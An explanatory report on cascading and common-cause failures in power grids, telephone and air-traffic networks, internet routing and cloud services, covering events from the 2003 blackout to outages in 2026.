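The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with power line failures in Ohio and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In its final report, published in April 2004, a joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:00 without the control room operators realising. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. None of them was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines then began to fail.

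This phase lasted about an hour, long enough for people to act. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider blackout. But without alarms, the operators did not understand how serious the situation was.

Just before 16:06, a relay disconnected another major line that had no fault. The line was overloaded and its voltage was low, a combination that produces relay measurements similar to those of a distant short circuit. Its power surged onto other routes, where more relays disconnected lines for the same reason. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down. In a branching process model, λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, was far higher at the end of the afternoon than at the beginning.

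### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The cause was high voltage rather than overloaded lines. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's press summary, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

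28 April 2025 was an ordinary spring day with a lot of solar power in the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission grid operator, decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. From about 10:30, the voltage began to vary noticeably.

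Then the grid began to oscillate, with power, voltage and frequency swinging up and down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, was mainly in Iberia, with a swing roughly every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to power-electronic converters in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, with a swing about every five seconds, and followed a pattern engineers already knew well, in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

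The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports to France, switched on more lines inside Spain, and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died away, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage within the permitted range. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

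Most renewable plants in Spain made the problem worse because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated. For example, a solar farm that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW. The local networks' net demand rose by about 317 MW, partly because high voltage made rooftop solar panels switch off.

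After that, the grid collapsed in about half a minute:

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Many more plants |
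| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | All |

ENTSO-E estimates that about 2.5 GW had been lost by 12:33:18, made up of the three large disconnections and the 525 MW from small plants and local networks. Every plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others and pushed more of them over their limits. This feedback makes the event a cascade rather than a common-cause failure.

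Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls, and the underlying problem here was high voltage. Cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because it leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. The direct-current link was also still sending a fixed amount of power to France. This setting had helped to calm the oscillations, but it was now taking power from a grid that was short of generation.

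### Causes and disputes

The panel found no single root cause, but it regarded voltage control as the central problem. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage, and operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand. Several large conventional power stations met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how these stations should respond to rapid changes, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target.

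Spain's voltage limits left little room for error. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators were therefore free to disconnect while the grid was still within its legal limit.

Some plants disconnected even earlier. At Granada, the transformer's protection tripped when the voltage on the transmission side was only 417.9 kV. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage, and others tripped instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation adds that some measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements.

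The panel could not establish why most of the early disconnections happened. Plant owners said they had no fault recordings, and many clocks were not accurate enough to show the exact order of events. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) therefore questions how complete the panel's account of the causes can be. The gaps matter more for deciding which company was at fault than for the main finding, because voltage records show the rapid rise and the grid clearly had no fast way to stop it.

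The public argument has mostly been about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government and some experts denied that these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout. Critics often say that solar farms lack inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating machines that slows changes in frequency. In the panel's simulations, Iberia still fell out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said at a press briefing covered by Science Media Centre Spain that the problem was voltage control, regardless of the type of generation.

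Cortinas is right about the technology, since renewable plants can control voltage if their owners set them up to do so. But Spain's plants were not set up that way, and they were supplying much of the power at the time. Renewable industry associations blame the rules, saying in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that renewable plants were not legally allowed to help control voltage until Spain changed the procedure in June 2025. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the shortfall and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The case fits Ding's objection to Perrow, because specialists knew of the weakness and had a remedy. Perrow's theory better explains how a standard response to oscillations helped create a voltage problem, although engineers know that lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

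Red Eléctrica and the large electricity companies also blame each other. Red Eléctrica says conventional power stations did not absorb the reactive power they should have, while the companies say it scheduled too few of these stations. The panel's findings partly support both sides, since several stations did underperform and Red Eléctrica had chosen not to replace the missing unit in Andalusia. The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Experts from Austria and Hungary led it, though some might doubt its independence because Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator both had members on it.

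The panel recommended that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit. It also advised grid operators to check relay settings and redesign their emergency plans to deal with rapid voltage changes. These recommendations are voluntary. The risk extends beyond Spain, since Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E has also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage.

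### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid planners, who have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, now also have to prepare for the sudden loss of a large group of customers. A data centre protects its computers and cooling equipment with an uninterruptible power supply, which switches to batteries or a generator when the grid voltage dips. If many data centres switch at once, the grid has too much generation and lightly loaded lines, so both frequency and voltage rise.

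On 10 July 2024, a 230 kV power line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds in northern Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. The first short circuit occurred at about 19:00, when a device that protects the line from lightning failed. Many faults on power lines are temporary, so automatic equipment reconnects the line after a pause to see whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited again each time equipment at either end reconnected it. The relays cleared each short circuit correctly in less than 0.07 seconds, but during each one the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

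About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres that the grid's own equipment had not disconnected. Most battery systems return their load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some data centres also count the dips. A typical scheme moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until a person switches it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

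Repeated attempts to reconnect a line usually restore it sooner, and a data centre has good reason to leave a supply that keeps failing. But together, the reconnection equipment and the counting scheme removed as much demand as a large city might use. This was mainly a common-cause failure, because the data centres all responded to the same dips. The loss of demand did little harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it back down by switching off capacitors.

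A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, but NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event so far took place on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data centre load switched to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports the findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A wire had pulled loose from its connection on a 230 kV line, apparently because bolts had been badly tightened. The relays again worked correctly. PJM's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, but operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres were back on grid power within half an hour.

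This event may have included a true cascade. PJM reports that a first group of data centres, using 2,970 MW, disconnected after the fault, and that the resulting high voltage caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. The feedback would resemble Spain's, except that customers rather than generators were leaving the grid. The evidence is preliminary. In Dominion's timeline, the second loss came ten seconds after another attempt to reconnect the line, so a new voltage dip could also explain it. The two sets of records also conflict on timing, because PJM's total demand had already fallen by almost 3,800 MW at 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss.

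None of these three events caused a blackout, so the danger of one is extrapolated from their growing size. Larger losses are possible because Dominion's two main clusters of data centres have reached peak loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, although not necessarily at the same time. AI is adding to this demand, but the devices that disconnected were ordinary power equipment, and the investigators do not say how much of the lost load was running AI.

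Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argues that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. He compares them with wind and solar plants, whose converters disconnected during minor disturbances until operators pressed for settings that let them "ride through", or stay connected. Stricter settings for data centres would shift some risk to their owners, who would have to keep computers and cooling equipment running through deeper or longer dips. Batteries that promptly return the load to the grid are a compromise, because they protect the computers and the grid loses the demand only briefly.

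In its 2025 review, NERC advised grid operators to obtain accurate models of large customers, study how much load a fault might remove, and consider data centres when setting equipment to reconnect lines. It also recommended limits on how fast large customers return, because a sudden surge of demand could cause a new imbalance. NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) announces a review of cryptocurrency mines that reduce their load during faults.

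As of August 2026, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. Wharton describes drafts that would require utilities to set connection requirements and planners to specify the data they need to model these loads. Under NERC's draft registration rules, sites of at least 50 MW would have to register if they connect at 100 kV or more. The first standards will not specify which voltage dips or frequency changes a data centre must ride through. NERC published a draft technical paper on those requirements in July, and PJM expects the requirements in 2027.

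## Telephone, radio and internet routing failures

A cut cable usually affects only the places it serves. Failures cover much wider areas when something goes wrong with the messages that network devices exchange about where to send traffic and which equipment is working. These messages belong to the control plane, which configures and directs a system rather than serving its users. In the failures below, almost all the cables, telephones and radios still worked.

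### How internet routes spread

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and each neighbour adds its own identifying number to the path and passes the announcement on. If network A owns a block and connects to B, which connects to C, then C receives a route to the block through B and then A.

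When a router receives announcements of several paths to the same block of addresses, it chooses between them according to its owner's commercial preferences and the length of each path. But if one announced block lies inside another, the router always uses the path announced for the smaller block to reach the addresses in it. A false announcement of a small block can therefore attract traffic from all over the world.

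Withdrawals spread in the same way but can take longer to settle. When A withdraws its block, C may still have a second path, learned from D, that also led to A. C sends traffic along this path, where it is lost, until D withdraws the path too. Facebook was unreachable for about six hours in October 2021 after its routers withdrew the routes to some of its own servers.

BGP dates from 1989, when the internet was small and many of its operators knew each other. The protocol has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true, and a router cannot observe distant networks directly, so by default it accepts what its neighbours announce. An operator can filter the announcements, but this requires an accurate list of the address blocks each neighbour may announce, which is hard to maintain when a neighbour has thousands of customers.

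### The route leak of June 2019

In a route leak, a network passes routes to neighbours that should not receive them. For example, a company may buy internet access from two providers in case one fails. It should not pass routes it learned from one provider to the other, because it would then be offering to carry traffic between them.

DQE Communications, an internet provider, used an automatic route optimiser that split blocks of addresses into smaller ones to steer traffic inside its own network. The optimiser split one block of 4,096 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, into two blocks of 2,048. On 24 June 2019, DQE sent these routes to a customer, the Pennsylvania steel company Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet.

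Routers preferred the blocks because they were smaller than the genuine ones. Traffic for thousands of networks headed through a small provider and a steel company, whose connections could not carry it. The leak lasted about two hours, and at the worst point Cloudflare lost about 15% of its worldwide traffic. The optimiser created the false routes, but they would have done little harm if any of the three companies had filtered them.

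### What route validation prevents

The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, a public system of signed records. The owner of an address block publishes a record of which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. A router that checks these records rejects any announcement that conflicts with them. Cloudflare had published a record that did not allow its block to be split, so Verizon would have rejected the two halves if it had checked the records.

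Validation now stops many leaks and false announcements from travelling far, because most of the largest carriers check the records. Since 2024, more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system, have also had records published by their owners. Routes without a record still pass unchecked.

The larger gap is that these records identify only the network at the end of the path. If Allegheny had leaked Cloudflare's original block of 4,096 addresses, the announcement would still have listed Cloudflare as the owner and passed the check. In January 2026, Cloudflare leaked routes from a router in Miami after an automated change left a filter too permissive, and this validation could not have detected the error. A newer type of record lists each network's providers, which would let routers detect leaks like these, where a path runs from one provider down to a customer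 and up to another provider. Few networks had adopted it by early 2026.

### Cloudflare's withdrawal of February 2026

No form of validation helps when the legitimate network withdraws its own routes. Some of Cloudflare's customers own blocks of addresses and have Cloudflare announce them. On 20 February 2026, a new automated clean-up job was supposed to remove the blocks that customers no longer wanted announced. It queried a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but the query included the filter's name without a value. The database software treated the empty value as no filter and returned every customer's blocks, which the job began to delete.

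Engineers stopped the job after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total. Many customers could restore their routes themselves through Cloudflare's website, but the job had also deleted some customers' settings, which engineers had to rebuild. Full recovery took about six hours.

The rest of the internet responded correctly to the withdrawals, so this was closer to a common-cause failure than a cascade. One ordinary program, not an AI system, removed all the routes. The error would have been much smaller if a limit on withdrawals had made the program stop and wait for a person, since a clean-up job rarely needs to delete a thousand blocks in an hour.

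### AT&T's collapse of January 1990

In a message storm, devices send signals about a fault, and these signals overload or disable other devices, which may then send more signals. Routing messages can also set off a storm, as in the 2022 outage at the Canadian operator Rogers, for example, when a flood of routes overwhelmed the core routers after staff removed a filter.

The classic case is the failure of AT&T's long-distance telephone network on 15 January 1990. The network's 114 large switches used a separate signalling network to exchange messages about calls and their own condition. In December 1989, AT&T had installed new software to help switches return to service faster after a fault. Previously, a recovering switch had sent its neighbours a special message when it returned to service. With the new software, it started sending calls again without that message, and its neighbours treated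 the first call message as the sign that it had recovered.

The failure began at about 14:25 and proceeded as follows:

1. A switch in New York detected a minor fault, told its neighbours to stop sending it calls, and reset itself. This took a few seconds and was normal.
2. It resumed work and sent out call messages.
3. A neighbouring switch received the first message and began to update its record of which switches were working.
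4. A second message from New York arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before the update had finished. A programming error made the neighbour overwrite some of its own data.
5. The neighbour's error checks found the damage, so it told its own neighbours to stop sending calls and reset itself.
6. When it recovered, it sent out call messages, and some of the switches that received them failed in the same way.

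All 114 switches ran the same software, so the defect was a common cause, but each switch failed only when another one triggered it. A switch could also fail again after recovering, so a fault lasting a few seconds turned into a nine-hour outage. About half of the calls attempted on the network did not go through.

Standard resets did not work, but engineers stopped the failure at about 23:30 by reducing the number of messages on the signalling network. A branching process shows why this could work. Suppose a recovering switch sends each of the other 113 switches one message per second, at random moments. The chance that a second message follows the first within a hundredth of a second is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. Each recovery disables about 1.1 other switches on average, so λ is above 1 and the failure can continue. Halving the message rate reduces λ to about 0.56, and the failure dies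 out. The real message rates were different and varied between switches, but the same reasoning applies.

### The US air traffic network failure of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a message storm disrupted the network that carries radar data and radio communications for US air traffic controllers. The contractor L3Harris runs this network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has been replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. That day, an L3Harris technician was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

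Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, enough to overwhelm older equipment. Communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the trouble affected both primary and backup lines, so controllers could not simply switch to the backup.

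The disruption started at about 15:30 Eastern time. The national ground stop, which kept departing aircraft on the ground, lasted from 15:54 to 20:15, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026). It was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

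Stopping departures relieved some of the pressure on controllers, because fewer aircraft then depended on an unreliable network. It also spread the disruption to the airlines, whose aircraft and crews ended up in the wrong places. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* cites a count of 827 diverted flights by 19:05, of which 670 had returned to their departure airports.

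L3Harris blocked traffic from the two suspected sources, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

### Conflicting explanations

On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade of a circuit from copper to fibre. It said this had set off a flood of messages, and that it had asked the manufacturer to change the router's software.

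At congressional hearings in December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, blamed an improper configuration and "a bad installation" rather than confirming this explanation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, a fault he did not know about in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, and signals flooded the network over a backup copper line. Bedford based this account on a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating.

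The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate panel that a misconfigured router had created a "loop of data", according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). He called it the vendor's error but said the FAA needed to supervise its contractors more closely.

These accounts may be partly compatible. A faulty fibre line could have pushed traffic onto the copper line, where an incompatibility between routers caused the flood. The evidence for a wider equipment problem is mixed. WPXI (2026) reports that 68 routers of the same model were already running, which suggests something about El Dorado was unusual. But a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also had problems, which are harder to attribute to one technician's mistake. L3Harris's records might show the cause, but Duffy said the company had refused to hand them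 over, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Bedford said the FAA had not been able to interview the technician.

Under either explanation, the network had no barrier to stop one site's messages from reaching equipment across the country. Duffy also said L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas lacked adequate equipment to monitor the network for problems.

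Some people suspected AI because the FAA had extended SMART, a new AI-based planning system, to all 22 centres only three days earlier (Boston 25 News, *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*). *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that government officials and the system's developer denied any connection. Both had an interest in denying it, but L3Harris and the FAA later attributed the failure to routers. SMART makes recommendations to people and does not control flights.

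### How many flights were cancelled

Published totals range from about 9,000 to more than 18,000, mainly because they cover different days and types of flight:

| Period | Cancellations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12,462 | FAA count of all operators, including 9,082 cancellations by major airlines |
| Friday | 9,132 | FlightAware count of flights within, to or from the US |
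| Saturday | more than 6,400 | FlightAware count |
| Sunday | more than 2,220 | FlightAware count |
| Friday to Sunday | more than 17,000 | Counts by data firms including Flighty and Cirium |
| Three days | more than 18,000 | Total reported at the time of the December hearings |

Private flights explain most of the difference between the two Friday figures. Bedford broke a rounded total of 12,000 into about 9,000 commercial and 3,000 private flights, according to Dnews' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The same report's total of more than 16,000 for Friday and Saturday appears to add a forecast of 4,000 to 5,000 Saturday cancellations to the 12,000. That forecast was too low, judging by the Saturday count in EconoTimes' *U.S. Air Travel Remains Disrupted Sunday as 2,000 Flights Are Canceled* (2026).

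FlightAware's three daily figures add up to about 17,750, close to both the total of more than 17,000 in Bloomberg's *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage* and the later figure of 18,000. Probably few of these flights would have been cancelled anyway, since one count for the following Monday shows only 73 cancellations out of 25,586 flights. About 18,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate for airline cancellations over the three days. The often-repeated figure of 1.5 million passengers is a less useful measure of the damage because it includes everyone booked to leave US airports after 16:00 on Friday, even those whose flights eventually left.

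## Cloud, DNS and content-delivery outages

Cloud companies rent out computing power from large data centres. They divide their systems so that a fault in one place should stay there. These divisions work fairly well against fires and power cuts, but much less well against faults in the software that manages every division at once. Such faults caused four large outages in 2025.

### How cloud services are divided

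A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as London or northern Virginia. It contains several availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and cooling. Zones are meant to contain failures, so a program with copies running in three zones should keep working if one zone fails.

The control plane manages all of this. According to BTW Media, it determines whether customers may create resources, whether their requests are within quota and where traffic should go. The data plane does the customers' work. Programs that are already running can often survive a brief loss of the control plane, but they may be unable to get a new server or switch to a backup.

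Two other services connect users to the cloud. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If a DNS record is empty, users cannot find the servers it should point to, even if those servers are working. A content-delivery network has servers in many cities, which receive users' requests and pass them on to a website's own computers when necessary. When the network fails, users cannot reach the website.

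A shared control plane can cause far more downtime than simultaneous failures of independent zones. Suppose three zones are each down 0.1% of the time, independently of one another. All three would be down together for about 0.03 seconds a year. If they also share a control plane that is down 0.01% of the time and stops all three when it fails, the service would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and adding more zones would not reduce this.

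### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in northern Virginia, its most popular region according to InfoQ (2025). The fullest account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). All times below are Pacific, three hours behind Virginia.

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. A large set of load balancers spreads requests across its servers, and software automatically updates the load balancers' DNS records. One component, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive. Three DNS Enactors, each in a different zone, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one fails.

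The software had a race condition, a defect that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check of the plan's age was now out of date.
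4. The fast Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. This included the old plan that had just come back into use.
5. The deletion removed every address from the record and left the software unable to apply any further plans.

No Enactor had broken down. The backup arrangement itself made the interaction possible, which fits Perrow's argument about redundancy. But the defect was fairly easy to understand, and checking the plan's age at the moment of writing could have prevented it.

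From 23:48, clients could not open new connections to DynamoDB through its main address in the region. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records at 02:25. By then, the failure had spread to EC2, the service for renting virtual servers.

EC2's management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Running virtual servers kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. AWS had no established procedure for it. At 04:14, engineers limited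 the incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which cleared the queues.

New virtual servers could then start, but many had no working network connection because the system that distributes network settings had its own backlog. Health checks for another AWS service, the Network Load Balancer, tested new servers before their settings had arrived, so the same equipment could fail one check and pass the next. Each failed check took load-balancing capacity out of service, even when that capacity was healthy. The changing results also overloaded the health-check system, which then triggered automatic switches away from entire zones and removed still more capacity, much as protective relays can worsen a blackout.

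AWS recovered in this order:

| Time on 20 October | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 02:25–02:40 | DynamoDB becomes reachable as computers discard their saved copies of the empty record |
| 05:28 | EC2 has leases on all its physical servers again |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off automatic switching between zones, and healthy load balancers return to service |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
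| 13:50 | EC2 is fully working, after engineers lift the last limits on requests |
| 14:09 | Engineers turn automatic switching back on |
| 14:20 | Services for running containers (packaged programs) recover, and the main event ends |

The DynamoDB failure lasted less than three hours, so most of the outage came from the failures it triggered. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, did not regain service until 04:05 the next day because their systems had been trying to replace servers while EC2 could not start any.

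Copies of DynamoDB tables in other regions kept working, although updates between them and Virginia were delayed. But the regions were not completely separate, and some customers elsewhere could not sign in to AWS's management website. For about an hour and a half, Redshift also rejected queries in every region from customers who used one common type of login, because it looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. An account system was sending it invalid data, and the website's designers had planned only for that system to stop responding.

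At least 11 of the 18 public outage summaries that AWS has listed since 2011 concern its US East region in Virginia. AWS publishes these summaries only for events with broad impact, and a fault in a popular region affects more customers, so the count does not show that the region is badly run.

### Bad data sent around the world

The other three outages of 2025 were mainly common-cause failures. Each company sent faulty data to servers around the world, and the servers failed because they all handled it the same way.

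Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's report on its outage of 12 June. A program called Service Control checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorised and within quota. In May, Google added a new type of quota check and released the code one region at a time. The release revealed no problem because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June, Google made such a change with some fields accidentally left blank, and its database copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

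Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In Google's large Iowa region, however, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces an earlier Google statement that the outage had not affected existing streaming services or rented infrastructure. This is usual when a control plane fails but the data plane keeps working.

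Cloudflare's failure on 18 November reached the data plane too. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the characteristics, or "features", that it uses. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it rebuilt this file from a database query every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. After staff changed the database's permissions, the query began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit, and the software that carries customers' traffic crashed.

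Staff were updating the database gradually, so at first the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which made engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down. Engineers stopped distributing new files almost three hours after the first errors and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30 UTC. The file belonged to an AI product, but an ordinary query and a size limit caused the failure, not the model's predictions.

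Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content-delivery network, failed twice in October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), who work at Microsoft, describe both outages in *Azure Front Door*. On 9 October, staff were removing faulty customer settings by hand and bypassed a protection system that had blocked those settings. The settings then crashed some servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. On 29 October, a different set of faulty settings got through the protection system and reached the whole network.

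Microsoft used a staged rollout on 29 October, in which a change goes to a few servers first and continues only if they stay healthy. But the new settings caused a crash only during a delayed clean-up task, after the servers had passed their checks. The rollout had also replaced the "last known good" copy, which Microsoft keeps for emergencies, with the faulty version. Restarting the crashed software required reloading hundreds of thousands of customer settings, which took about four and a half hours. The whole disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025).

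Motter and Lai's model, in which failed nodes pass their load to the others, has some support in the Front Door outage of 9 October but fits the larger outage poorly. Modern Work Mindset's blog post *Azure Front Door as Single Point of Failure* (2025) reports that rerouted traffic overloaded other sites on 9 October, though Tiwari and colleagues do not mention such an overload. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Microsoft, attributes the larger outage to servers across the global fleet that failed to load properly. Overload was mainly a danger during recovery, and Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored traffic gradually to avoid it.

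### Google's London failure of October 2026

The London failure started with a physical fault of the kind that zones are supposed to keep from spreading. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre in one of its three London zones normally had two main power feeds, A and B, plus batteries and diesel generators. On 20 October 2026, workers had disconnected feed B inside the building for repairs, and at 06:53 an underground cable fault cut off feed A.

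The generators should then have started automatically. Two controllers, a primary and a backup, monitored the voltage on both feeds. But the sensor for feed B was on the utility's side of the open circuit breaker, where the cable was still live. The controllers did not check whether the breaker was closed, so they registered a healthy supply and never started the generators. The backup made the same error as the primary because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

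The batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controllers blocked the transfer because of the same voltage reading. The zone lost power at about 07:00. Staff connected a standby supply by 07:54, but engineers then had to check storage devices that had shut down abruptly. Most customers' services did not return until 13:08.

Programs in the other two London zones also had problems because traffic and databases moved there all at once and used up the available capacity. Some control-plane software in the healthy zones was also still sending requests to the failed zone and waiting for responses. Apigee, which manages requests between programs, should have kept its three copies of certain data in separate zones, but a scheduling error had put two of them in the failed zone, and the remaining copy could not operate alone. Other services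 contained the failure well. For customers who had set up copies of their Bigtable databases in other zones, Bigtable switched to those copies as intended. Google found no effects outside the London region.

### What would have limited the damage

Cloud engineers have three common defences against such failures. One is staged rollout. Another is static stability, which means that a system can keep working in its current state when something it depends on fails, without having to start new servers or fetch new settings. Customers can also run copies of a service in several regions. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would have helped:

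| Outage | Staged rollout | Static stability | Several regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Little, since no new release set it off | Much, for customers with enough servers already running and no need for DynamoDB | Much, apart from some logins and queries |
| Google, June 2025 | Much, if it had covered policy data as well as code | Much, if requests could continue without the quota check | Little, as every region failed |
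| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Much | Much, if servers had kept the old file | Little, as every site received the bad file |
| Azure, 29 October 2025 | Little at the speed Microsoft used | Much, if servers had kept the old settings | Little, as the failure was global |
| Google London, October 2026 | None | Much, with enough spare capacity in the other zones | Much |

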